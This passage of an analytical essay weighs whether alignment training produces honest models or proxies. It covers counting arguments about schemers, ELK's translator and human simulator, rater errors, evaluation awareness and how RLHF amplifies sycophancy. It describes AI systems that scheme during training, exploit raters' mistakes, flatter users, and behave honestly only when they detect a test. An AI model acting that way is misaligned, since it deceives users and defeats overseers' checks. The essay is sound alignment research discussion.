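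*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning only a few neighbouring layers of a network spread an unsafe persona further beyond its training data when those layers were early than when they were late. The training examples, and so the evidence about the Assistant's character, were the same whichever layers were trained. How far a trait spreads must therefore depend partly on where in the network training makes its changes, a factor that a purely Bayesian account leaves out.

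According to the piggyback hypothesis, another proposal from 2026, broad generalisation comes from prompt tokens (words, word fragments or formatting marks) shared by training examples and later conversations. For instance, chat models receive the same formatting text around every message. If training attached a habit to that text, the habit could reappear wherever the text did, regardless of the character implied by the training answers.

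Tan and colleagues' control prompts are evidence against the simplest version of this. The prompt about subtle errors and the prompt that merely mentioned code were both present throughout training and absent at the test, and the surrounding format was the same. Only the prompt that described the flaw, the one about subtle errors, kept the misalignment from spreading, so shared tokens can't be the whole explanation. They could still contribute if the prompt's meaning determines how much of a habit training has to teach and the shared tokens carry that habit into new conversations.

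Researchers could test this by changing the format between training and testing while keeping the same implied character. For example, they could train a model to be honest in chats, then test it on a long task with no user to talk to. The model should stay honest if it learned honesty as a trait of the Assistant, but it might not if it learned honesty as a response to chat formatting.

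## Whether counting possible goals favours the proxy

A small change may be enough to make a model act on its concept of honesty, but other small changes may produce other dispositions that fit the same 10,000 ratings. Some pessimists think the number of alternatives is a reason to expect training to produce one of them. If this counting argument works, it hardly matters how good the model's concepts are, because the intended disposition is still only one of very many that fit the ratings.

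### From many goals to the wrong goal

In its simplest form, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many dispositions fit the training data.
2. Very few of them are what the developers intend.
3. So training will probably produce one of the others.

The conclusion follows from the first two statements only if training doesn't strongly favour the intended disposition over the others. Most of the dispute is about that assumption.

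The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a popular version of the counting argument. In its example, an AI trained to paint a barn red may not care much about red barns. It might like moving its arm smoothly, seeing bright colours or getting approving looks. Most likely it has a mixture of such preferences, since many mixtures would get the barn painted.

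Carlsmith sets out a counting argument about schemers, models that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during a training episode. If it isn't scheming, it has to want the coins, something very closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. These are fairly specific goals. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, because any of these might give it a reason to collect the coins for now. So among the possible models that earn high reward, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers, and other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

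The approval-seeking model from the 10,000 answers is not a schemer. It has one specific goal, approval, which it pursues in every answer. In Carlsmith's version of the counting argument, the many possible goals all belong to schemers. Even if the argument succeeds, it therefore gives little support to the approval-seeking hypothesis, which has been the strongest challenge to the optimistic claim so far.

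### The strict form and the hazy form

Carlsmith doesn't endorse what he calls the strict counting argument, which infers that training probably selects a schemer because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. The argument treats every model as equally likely, although schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that could matter to gradient descent. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican one. Counting restaurants gives a 91% probability that Bob ate Chinese food, but he may prefer Mexican food. Someone who knows nothing about his tastes might do better to give each cuisine a probability of 50%.

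Carlsmith is instead moved by what he calls the hazy argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming and still earn high reward, so without a strong reason to think training avoids them all, scheming deserves substantial weight. The number of possible goals still matters in this argument. Carlsmith would give less weight to the possibility that a model fakes good behaviour to get its developers a pay rise, since that depends on one odd goal. He admits that the argument is "unprincipled and informal". *Scheming AIs* (2023) puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model that understands its situation and is trained with standard methods on long real-world tasks.

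The strict form would refute the optimistic claim. The hazy form only requires anyone who makes the claim to explain what training favours, which the premises of SELECTION and DEARER RIVALS are supposed to do.

### The same count applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody of the counting argument. A network overfits when it matches its training data but fails on new cases of the same kind. A network that generalises has to implement a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything outside the training set. In the parody, there are therefore "more" networks that overfit, so training should produce one of them. Before deep learning, many people did expect models with more parameters than data points to overfit.

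Belrose and Pope take their example from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which trained transformers to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. According to Belrose and Pope, the training set contained 992 problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions are useless, because a typical one gets only about 5,000 of the remaining problems right. The software Belrose and Pope tried couldn't calculate the tiny share that gets more than half right, but using logarithms gives roughly one in 10^185,000,000. Yet trained networks learn to solve addition problems they haven't seen.

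Training can also find the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and others, who rewarded networks for doing badly on data outside the training set. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Many of them had weights close to those of the solution that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%. Wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, even though they can represent more bad functions.

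This convincingly refutes the strict form of the counting argument. Even if most functions that fit the training data have a property, it doesn't follow that the trained network will have it. But the refutation is less reassuring about honesty, because an approval-seeking model hasn't overfitted. If the developer held back 1,000 of the rated answers as a test, the approval-seeking model would do as well on them as the honest model, and better wherever the raters were fooled. Good performance on the test would show that the model had learned a real pattern in the ratings, but that pattern could be what raters approve of rather than what is honest.

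Carlsmith replied to the parody by continuing the story about Bob, supposing that last week Bob went golfing, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. We learn that he likes golf, but not much about where he eats. Similarly, learning that training avoids overfitting would count against scheming only if we could name the property that training favours and show that schemers lack it. Carlsmith noted that a schemer pursues the same goal on the training data and on new data, so that property can't be consistent behaviour. The obvious candidate is simplicity, so the next question is whether schemers are simpler.

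### What indifference assumes

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for the faces of a die because people make dice to land on each face equally often, but it fails for the angles at which a die could come to rest, since dice almost never balance on a corner.

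The answer also depends on how we divide up the possible results of safety training, even when the training itself is the same. If we treat the possibilities as equally likely and divide them into "honest" and "not honest", honesty has a probability of one half. If we list honesty, approval-seeking and "makes only literally true statements", honesty has a probability of one third. If we replace approval-seeking with a separate entry for seeking the approval of each of 998 raters, the probability of honesty falls to one in a thousand.

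A forum post from May 2026 makes this point with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a straight line across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on the procedure for drawing it, which "at random" doesn't specify. If we choose the line's two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3, because the second endpoint has to land in the third of the circumference opposite the first. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2, because the point has to be in the inner half of the radius. If we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the probability is 1/4, because the midpoint has to fall in an inner circle with a quarter of the area.

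The post's author thinks counting goals has the same defect, and compares it to reading areas off a map on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. In the discussion, the author added that of all the DNA sequences that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps a vanishing fraction would produce legs, but natural selection arrived at legs without difficulty. The author was equally sceptical of anyone who uses such reasoning to be confident that AI will be safe.

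A commenter objected that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any space of possibilities, unless somebody builds very specific information into it. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. A more direct answer for language models is that pretraining does build in very specific information. The commenter seemed to agree. In numbers admittedly made up for illustration, the commenter gave a randomly chosen superintelligent network practically no chance of being friendly, but guessed about 20% if it came from a pretrained model and perhaps 50% after further training. On those figures, the chance of friendliness depends far more on training than on the original count.

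Carlsmith objected that Belrose and Pope offer nothing to replace indifference. If you wake up in one of a thousand identical white rooms, it seems reasonable to think you are about equally likely to be in any of them, even though nobody designed the situation to be fair. He is probably right that we can't avoid some reasoning of this kind when we know nothing else. But we do know something about pretrained networks, so we shouldn't rely on indifference alone.

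### Whether a model has a slot for its goal

Belrose and Pope also criticise a possible defence of the argument. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests that we may apply indifference to whatever is explanatorily basic, but not to its effects. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, we could then spread our probability evenly over goals without doing so over behaviours. This would block the parody about overfitting while leaving the counting argument about scheming intact.

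Rescuing the counting argument this way requires what Belrose and Pope call goal realism. On this view, a model might have a slot that holds its goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains, so if "staples" replaced "paperclips", the same engine would pursue staples. Belrose and Pope prefer goal reductionism, the view that a model learns many habits triggered by different situations, and that talk of goals is only a way of summarising those habits.

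One of their reasons is that an engine able to pursue any goal would be inefficient. It would have to keep information that is useless for its actual goal, and networks usually do better when developers train them as a whole for a task than when developers assemble them from reusable parts. Wentworth replied that evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, and they turned out very modular.

Belrose and Pope also argue that even a model with an explicit objective need not pursue it in any general way. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates the chance that each leads to a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With enough plans to choose from, they expect the system to exploit quirks of the classifier, for example by telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate,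 rather than blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. That would be less frightening than scheming, but the system would still be following a proxy instead of behaving as intended.

Belrose and Pope's last example is the closest to the problem of the 10,000 ratings. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where most black dots are flies, a frog with either aim catches the same number of flies, so natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor took this as an objection to Darwin's theory. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no inner goal that precise. Evolution and gradient descent only have to produce systems that behave the right way "in all scenarios they are likely to encounter".

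The honesty example depends on which scenarios separate the intended goal from the proxy. The two can lead to different answers when a user asks about a failed software repair that the rater couldn't have tested, and a deployed model will meet many such questions. Goal reductionism replaces the two goals with two sets of habits, but the difficulty remains. Both sets produce the same behaviour on the training data and different behaviour later, so we still need to know which one the model learned. One reader made a similar point about evolution by citing South Korea's fertility rate, which had fallen to 0.78 children per woman.

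Belrose later said the essay wasn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. Carlsmith pointed out that people buy a flight to New York because they want to go there, and that a model as strategic as a person would have goals in whatever sense people do. The dispute matters a good deal for scheming, which needs a lasting goal, but less for approval-seeking, which could be just a habit.

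### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger agreed that counting functions gives the wrong answer, but argued that we should count programs, or algorithms, instead. His example was a set of points that lie on a straight line. In the parody, there is one way to learn the line and a huge number of ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. Hubinger replied that there are also a huge number of ways to implement the line, since one can take the shortest program that does so and add any amount of unused code.

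Suppose every program for the addition problem is 20,000 bits long. A table of the 992 training answers takes up about 14,000 bits, because each answer needs a little over 14. The other 6,000 bits can be anything, so roughly 2^6,000 programs contain the table. If a general rule for addition takes 1,000 bits, the other 19,000 can be anything, so roughly 2^19,000 programs implement the rule. They outnumber the programs that contain the table by about 2^13,000 to 1. The program lengths are invented, but programs with the rule are more numerous whenever the rule is much shorter than the table. A proper count therefore predicts that networks generalise, so their success at addition isn't evidence against this kind of counting.

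For a network, the closest equivalent to counting programs would be counting settings of its weights, and Hubinger said he would happily do this if anyone understood them well enough. One reply was that the right calculation would use the actual probabilities with which developers draw the initial weights, so it wouldn't rely on indifference and could hardly be called counting. Belrose is studying networks' bias toward simple functions, and "would be shocked" if it had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

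Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. The counting argument is that goals like "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus" far outnumber "the goal is helpfulness". The simplicity argument is that "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness". A model with the shorter specification takes its goal from whatever happens to be in the slot after "is". If it takes 20 bits to write "helpfulness", leaving the slot unspecified saves 20 bits, but only one of the 2^20 (about a million) ways to fill those bits is helpfulness. Either method gives odds of about a million to one against helpfulness.

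Byrnes argues that a model with a random goal would fit the safety data because a capable enough model would see that the best way to achieve any goal is to scheme and give the right answers during training. If so, no rating can rule out any possible goal.

The argument depends mostly on this step, which Byrnes limited to powerful AI that can already plan and deceive. He doubted that it was a good way to think about current language models, and he agreed that counting provides negligible evidence if scheming is "not really on the table for other reasons". He also accepted that deception takes more computation than honesty, since a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling. A learner that favours fast algorithms would therefore lean towards honesty, though perhaps only slightly.

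If a model isn't scheming, the ratings rule out most of the goals on the list. If such a model wanted staples, it would have no reason to answer users' questions well, so a handful of the 10,000 ratings would be enough to exclude it. The remaining goals have to be specified almost as carefully as honesty. Whether honesty or approval-seeking starts out more likely then depends on which takes fewer bits to specify, and the million random fillings don't affect that.

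### What is left for counting to do

Zack Davis, who reviewed *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* on the forum where it appeared, asked what counting contributes once we weight goals by simplicity. Counting works for a lottery because every ticket is equally likely to win. But if a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, some guesses about its bias are far more probable than others. We can therefore be confident that the bias is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible guess is wrong.

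Another commenter replied that the possible goals can be weighted by their probabilities, and that on any reasonable weighting, the generalisations we don't want vastly outweigh the ones we do. Davis thought this argument would also rule out much of what deep learning already does. For example, assistants trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in many other languages. An astronomical number of stranger rules fit the same English examples, but they seem more complicated than "follow the instruction".

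Davis didn't conclude that alignment is easy. The simplest generalisation need not be the one we want, and Davis cited a point from Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism, that human raters make systematic errors that a model can learn. This is the same problem as the 40 fooled ratings, and it would remain even if only two dispositions fitted the data. Davis later lowered the review's rating of the essay because of Byrnes's comment, explaining that the review had assumed that networks favour fast algorithms as well as ones with short descriptions.

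So the number of possible goals doesn't show that a model will learn a proxy, unless the model is already capable of scheming and nothing in its training counts against scheming. Refuting the counting argument doesn't show that the model will learn honesty either, though Belrose and Pope sometimes write as if it did. They say that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want", and that otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. But a model that tells customers what they want to hear can be very useful economically, at least until the software it repaired fails.

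They do offer some direct evidence about inductive bias, and partly because of it they put the probability of spontaneous scheming at 0.1% or less, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Both points apply only to scheming, since an approval-seeker needs no long chain of reasoning and behaves the same way before and after deployment. If these biases are real, they rule out scheming, the alternative that benefits most from counting, but they don't favour honesty over proxies that are just as smooth and shallow.

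## Proxies that are themselves human concepts

For thousands of years, people have written about how to win approval. If pretraining makes honesty simple to act on because the model already has the concept, it may make approval-seeking simple too, and DEARER RIVALS would then be false. Approval-seeking also matches the ratings better than honesty does wherever raters make mistakes, which casts doubt on FIT. Optimists can't answer this objection by pointing to how much a base model has learned, because the objection also depends on the model having learned a lot about people.

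### Other concepts in the same text

Human writing describes courtiers who flatter kings, witnesses coached to seem honest, and clerks who recite company policy. It also includes marking guides, instructions for raters, and research papers about reinforcement learning from human feedback. A base model that predicts this text well presumably has concepts of approval, seeming honest, company policy, and how raters judge.

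A model could learn any of these proxies instead of honesty. Suppose again that a user asks whether a software repair works, and the model's internal activity represents that it fails. A model that seeks approval says it works. One that tries to seem honest might say it works but admit that no repair is perfect. One that follows company policy might decline to comment and suggest contacting support. If raters tend to favour long answers, a model that predicts their judgments might say it works and add a long explanation. But when the repair works and the rater knows it, all of these models might say it works.

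A commenter under *Alignment By Default* doubted that "human values" is a single thing the way a tree is, and suspected that the proxy is often the more natural abstraction. The commenter's main hope was that proxies would be too specific to one training task to have come up in pretraining. But people write a lot about how they train AI systems and what goes wrong, so a model that predicts this writing probably represents those proxies quite well.

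Another commenter noted that a system that is very good at prediction will have a concept of what people *say* about values, and probably a separate one for each group of people. If the training data consist of what people say, one of these concepts is likely to match the data better than the values themselves do, and this becomes more likely as the number of such concepts grows. Wentworth basically agreed. He said this was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis was right, and that his estimate of 10 to 20% was mostly based on it.

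Elsewhere in the discussion, someone asked Wentworth whether his proposal relied on few natural abstractions being close to human values, and he replied "Basically, yes". That is hard to reconcile with his concession about the many concepts of what people say.

The second commenter also suggested temporarily removing the concepts of what people say, so that training would have to use the values instead, but didn't expect this to work. Researchers could now try it by suppressing individual directions in a model's activity. They would first have to tell the direction for approval from the one for honesty, and Jayabahu's probe showed how easily data can mislead researchers when two things in it always agree.

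### What the model believes and what a person would conclude

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use an imaginary AI that guards a diamond to illustrate the problem. One part, the predictor, works out what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. After some sequences, the camera would still show the diamond even though a thief had taken it. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the theft or the camera trick. The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", but they can only provide answers for cases that people understand.

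Two different reporters would get all of those cases right. The direct translator translates the predictor's representation of the diamond into human terms. The human simulator infers what a person watching the predicted video would conclude and gives that as its answer. If the thief has left no visible trace, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

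In the software example, the translator reports that the repair fails, and the simulator reports whatever the rater would conclude after reading the answer. The simulator is close to the approval-seeking model, but it only has to predict a person's judgment, not seek approval. Since people supplied the labels by making such judgments, Christiano and colleagues remark that the simulator is in some sense the correct account of where the labels came from.

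### Which of the two is simpler

There is a good argument that the translator takes less to describe than the simulator. The simulator needs a full account of how people picture the world and draw conclusions from what they see, whereas the translator needs only a dictionary of where the predictor represents each human concept. But that dictionary grows as the predictor becomes larger and less like a human mind, while the account of people stays the same length. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the simulator could be simpler for a large enough predictor.

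They work this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stay still. To say whether an object is present, the translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, so the translator's length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the object. The simulator needs only the people's rules of thumb for how such objects behave. The length of these rules grows more slowly, so the simulator is shorter if the objects are big enough.

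A penalty on computation might favour honest answers, because the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to reason through everything a person would infer from the video. The penalty could fail if the training questions are easy for a simulated person, or if the predictor has so many variables that looking up even one fact takes a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues still found this approach much more hopeful than penalising length.

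A related idea is to favour reporters that use the early steps of the predictor's calculation, since the predictor computes that a thief has taken the diamond before it computes what the camera will show. The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the thief takes it, so the simulator can use earlier steps than a reporter that answers truthfully.

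The Alignment Research Center then held a contest for better ideas. *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but found a counterexample to each of the main types. One group of proposals relied on continuity. In a series of thefts, a screen showing a false picture goes up in front of the camera, each time twice as fast as before. Eventually it goes up between two frames, and the simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing in the world has changed since the previous theft. The translator's answer stays the same, so a preference for smooth functions might favour it. But if the predictor stores its beliefs as something like sentences, a tiny change inside the network, such as inserting a "not", can represent a huge change in the world, and the translator's honest answers would then jump instead.

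These counterexamples don't show how often training would go wrong. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work however the network thinks, so they reject any method that fails in even one imaginable case. They thought it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would produce honest answers to hard ones. In an earlier 2021 post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano explained the underlying hope that a model may have some simple way to put its beliefs into words. He said many of the optimistic machine-learning researchers he had talked to expected to find a way to make models generalise like this.

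Both the translator and the simulator are easier to learn in a language model than in the diamond's guard. A model that learned about the world from human text probably represents much of it in human terms, so the translator should need only a short mapping from the model's concepts to ours. But predicting text also means predicting people, and the simulator can use what the model has already learned about them. One of Christiano's two reasons why honest answering might lose to simulation is that a model that already predicts humans can reuse the same machinery to predict their ratings, but might have to build new machinery to express its own beliefs.

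One forum commenter made the same point about training models to confess their misbehaviour. The commenter argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback rarely requires a model to examine its own activity and report on it truthfully, whereas simulating what a person would say is a large part of what pretraining teaches. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* offers a partial reply. A model that predicts what humans think has to reason as humans do, which isn't simple even though the instruction "predict what humans think" is short.

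The lie-detection results also somewhat favour the translator. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that asking "Did you respond truthfully?" exposed most of the false denials they tested, so current models can often report what they represent about their own statements. A language model thus seems to have much of what either reporter would need, and nobody has measured which one would require the smaller change to the model. The premise DEARER RIVALS therefore has little support, because it requires honesty to be simpler than every rival, and the most obvious rival may be about equally simple.

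### Mistakes that follow a pattern

So far, both reporters have fitted the data perfectly. If a person mislabels even one example, the simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistake.

Networks can tolerate many random mistakes in their training labels. Networks trained to recognise handwritten digits still did well with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label was slightly more common than any particular wrong one. Random errors largely cancel out, but raters tend to make the same mistakes. They believe confident claims they can't check, and they like answers that agree with them. Yudkowsky, in his list of reasons for pessimism, describes such errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable". Because the errors are regular, a network can fit its training data better by learning them.

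The commenter on confessions gave an invented example about relationship advice. Suppose raters reward good advice 80% of the time, and reward what users of a popular forum would say 100% of the time. Training will then produce a model that imitates forum users. Even if the model starts out closer to giving good advice, every case where the two differ pushes it towards imitation.

Somebody replied that this assumes the model knows exactly how people will judge it. Raters differ, and a model often can't tell what they have access to. If it wrongly guesses that a rater can't run the software, it loses reward that an honest model would have earned. This is a good reason to use varied raters and unannounced checks. They help less with mistakes that nearly all raters make, since a model can predict those without knowing who is judging.

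Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to make data more forgiving towards an honest model:

- Penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better.
- Train a second AI to point out how the person might be mistaken, and discard the example if the person then becomes unsure.
- Look for the few examples that have the most influence on how the model behaves in confusing cases, and label them again more carefully.

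Developers can also create cases in which they know more than the rater. In the diamond story, a person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer and then label what happened. A software developer could similarly plant a fault that an ordinary rater would miss and reward the model for reporting it. These distinguishing examples favour honesty over pleasing an ordinary rater, but a slightly different proxy, "say what the best-informed person would conclude", would still fit all of them. Learning that proxy would be a large improvement, because it differs from honesty only when nobody could have found the fault.

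### A window between too little data and too much

Because a system can learn such patterns, Wentworth wanted data good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal how people produced the data. In *Alignment By Default*, he imagines data so noisy that they are consistent with human values, even though the process that produced them is only a proxy for those values. The system might then never learn that it could score better by modelling that process.

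Wentworth called this a window and warned that it "may not even exist". He thought most training objectives would be so bad that even a little data would distinguish them from human values. His more hopeful version relies on people trying many objectives and keeping the AIs that seem to do what they want. He expected this to fail mainly by producing systems that only appear to work, since the people choosing between AIs can be fooled in the same way as raters.

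Pretraining can make the window smaller, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 0.4% of answers fool the raters, always in the same way, and specifying this pattern takes 200 bits more than specifying honesty. On the earlier odds calculation, each mistaken rating favours the pattern by about 4.25 bits, so the pattern becomes the better explanation after 48 mistakes, or about 12,000 ratings. A developer with 10,000 ratings is still inside the window. Now suppose the base model already has a concept of how raters judge, and pointing to it takes only 20 bits more than pointing to honesty. Five mistakes are then enough, so the developer leaves the window after about 1,250 ratings.

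Lowering the raters' error rate would help more than collecting further ratings of the same quality. If only one answer in 10,000 fooled the raters, even the model that has already learned how raters judge answers would need about 50,000 ratings to encounter five mistakes.

### What greater capability does to the window

A more capable model probably needs fewer examples to learn that developers want honesty, which makes the window easier to enter. Christiano and colleagues point out that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, developers can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. But they add that some ways of learning from less data might favour the simulator, especially if the reporter shares parameters with a predictor that already contains a model of people.

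The same model also needs fewer mistakes to recognise how raters judge, so it leaves the window sooner. It is unclear which effect is larger. Raters don't improve with the model, though, and as it takes on harder tasks they can check less of what it tells them. Unless developers give raters better tools, their error rate rises as the model gets better at learning from errors. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites several studies in which larger models were more sycophantic, as one would expect if the window's upper limit falls as models grow. But those studies can't separate the effect of size from that of the models' training.

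Models can also often tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models were much better than chance at identifying a test's purpose. Today's models are considerably more capable than the ones in the study.

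This ability means a model could also learn the proxy of being honest when someone is likely to check. It also weakens the case for planted faults, since a model might recognise them as tests and report them while still hiding faults from ordinary users. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it, just as a model with a concept of honesty isn't necessarily honest. But if a model has a concept of being graded, a small change may be enough to make its behaviour depend on that concept too.

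### How heavier optimisation outweighs the starting point

The formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty on drift shows how much the pretrained starting point matters. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the ideal result is

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

with π₀ as the starting model, *r* as the reward and β as the strength of the penalty. On the Bayesian reading set out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the new odds of a false answer against an honest one are the old odds multiplied by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is how much more reward the false answer gets.

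Suppose the model initially gives the honest answer with probability 0.9 and the false answer with probability 0.1, and the false answer gets 1 more unit of reward because the rater can't check it. At β = 1, the odds of the false answer are (0.1/0.9) × 2.72, or about 0.30, which is a probability of 23%. At β = 0.25, the multiplier is *e*⁴, or about 55, and the probability rises to 86%. The table also shows a false answer with an initial probability of one in a thousand.

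| Penalty strength (β) | False answer, initially 10% | False answer, initially 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 5% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 96% |

Pretraining contributes a fixed factor, which is nine to one in favour of honesty in the first column of results. The factor from the reward grows without limit as β falls, and below a β of about 0.46 the false answer is more likely than the honest one. If the raters get the case right, the reward favours honesty instead, and at a β of 0.25 the probability of the false answer falls from 10% to 0.2%. If both answers get the same reward, the odds stay at nine to one however small β is.

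The two columns show how both sides of an online debate about this penalty can be right. The optimist said the penalty should stop a model from threatening or bribing raters, because doing so would take it a long way from its pretrained behaviour. The pessimist replied that pretraining makes raters' predictable mistakes easier to exploit. The penalty protects strongly against answers that the starting model would almost never give. It protects least against flattery, evasion and confident bluffing, which are common in human writing and so may have a starting probability much closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

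Shapira and colleagues used this formula to study when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They proved that this happens on a given prompt exactly when the average value of exp(*r*/β) over the starting model's answers is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. When optimisation is light, only the average rewards matter, and the change in the probability of agreement is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its starting value. A model that is already almost certain to correct the user therefore changes very little at first. This supports the optimistic view, because it means that confident knowledge from pretraining protects against a moderately biased reward.

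Under heavy optimisation, a behaviour's average reward can be a misleading guide to whether training will make it more common. For example, a model might start out equally likely to agree with a user or correct them. Raters give every correction a reward of 1 and most agreeing answers 0, but one agreeing answer in a hundred is so charming that they give it 3. Corrections earn far more on average, and at β = 1 training reduces agreement from 50% to 30%. With heavier optimisation, at β = 0.25, agreement rises to 97%, and almost all the agreeing answers are charming ones. A developer who tested the model after light training would see it becoming more honest and might reasonably decide to train it for longer.

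The same problem arises if developers sample several answers and keep the one with the highest reward, without changing the weights. If one answer in ten is flattering and the reward model always scores flattery highest, the top-scoring answer of ten will be flattering 65% of the time. Shapira and colleagues stress that optimisation amplifies a bias but doesn't create it, so the bias has to come from the learned reward and, before that, from the raters. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered. They propose correcting the reward with a penalty for agreement, just large enough to prevent sycophancy from increasing. Developers could only do this for errors they have noticed.

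The formula describes an ideal learner that can adjust its answer to each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning one answer affects others in ways the formula can't predict. Developers also limit drift by stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reported in 2023 that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with this method. With a penalty, models earned more of the measured reward for the same amount of drift, but they did no better at what the developers wanted.

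A 2020 experiment by Nisan Stiennon and others shows the whole pattern in a real system. They trained language models to summarise texts and varied the penalty for departing from the original model. As they relaxed the penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people liked the summaries more at first and then less. Some of the most heavily optimised summaries contained triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp". Human raters don't favour such text, so heavy optimisation can also find errors in the reward model that don't correspond to any human concept.

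### Whether sycophancy comes from pretraining

If base models already had a strong tendency to please, that would count against DEARER RIVALS. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues looked for this tendency in five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, comparing each base model with its tuned version (*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, 2026). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. In one version the user said "I think the answer is (C)", and others used an irrelevant fact, misleading examples or a false record of the model's own earlier answer. They counted how often models switched from the correct answer to the wrong one the cue suggested.

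Base models in four of the five families almost never switched. The base version of Llama switched 11 times and the tuned version about 5,950 times. For Gemma the figures were 62 and 5,220, and for Mistral 95 and 5,630. Qwen was the exception. Its base model switched 5,580 times, more often than its tuned version.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for a direction in each tuned model's activity that separated when it gave in from when it resisted. Subtracting this direction restored the correct answer in 7 to 20% of the cases where the model had given in, compared with under 5% for a random direction. To test whether the base models already contained the same distinction, they ran the same prompts through the base models and tried to predict from their activity which questions the tuned model would get wrong. After accounting for question difficulty, they found only a faint signal in the base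 models other than Qwen. They describe tuning as amplifying this signal three- to fivefold.

"Amplifying" may oversimplify what tuning did. The faint direction in the base models had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.10 with the direction in the tuned models, so tuning mostly built a new direction. The clearest trace in the base models was for the cue in which the user proposes an answer, which suggests that these models represent a user's opinion but that it has little effect on their answers.

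On balance, this study helps the critics more than the optimists. The tuned models started from base models that seldom gave in to a misleading cue, and training meant to make them better assistants taught them to do so thousands of times. Any advantage honesty had from pretraining wasn't enough to prevent this. The study gives less support to the critics' explanation that training picks out a concept of approval the model already has. An optimist can fairly blame the tuning data, which developers can change, rather than anything the base model learned in pretraining.

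The base models may still have had a concept of flattery. Researchers who followed OLMo-3 through pretraining found a direction for sycophancy early on, but they were looking for flattery as a trait in text, while Gupta and colleagues looked for signs that a model was about to give in. A model could represent the trait without showing those signs. Gupta and colleagues' experiment also required an immediate one-letter answer. In a small trial where models reasoned first, the direction was much weaker and mostly different.

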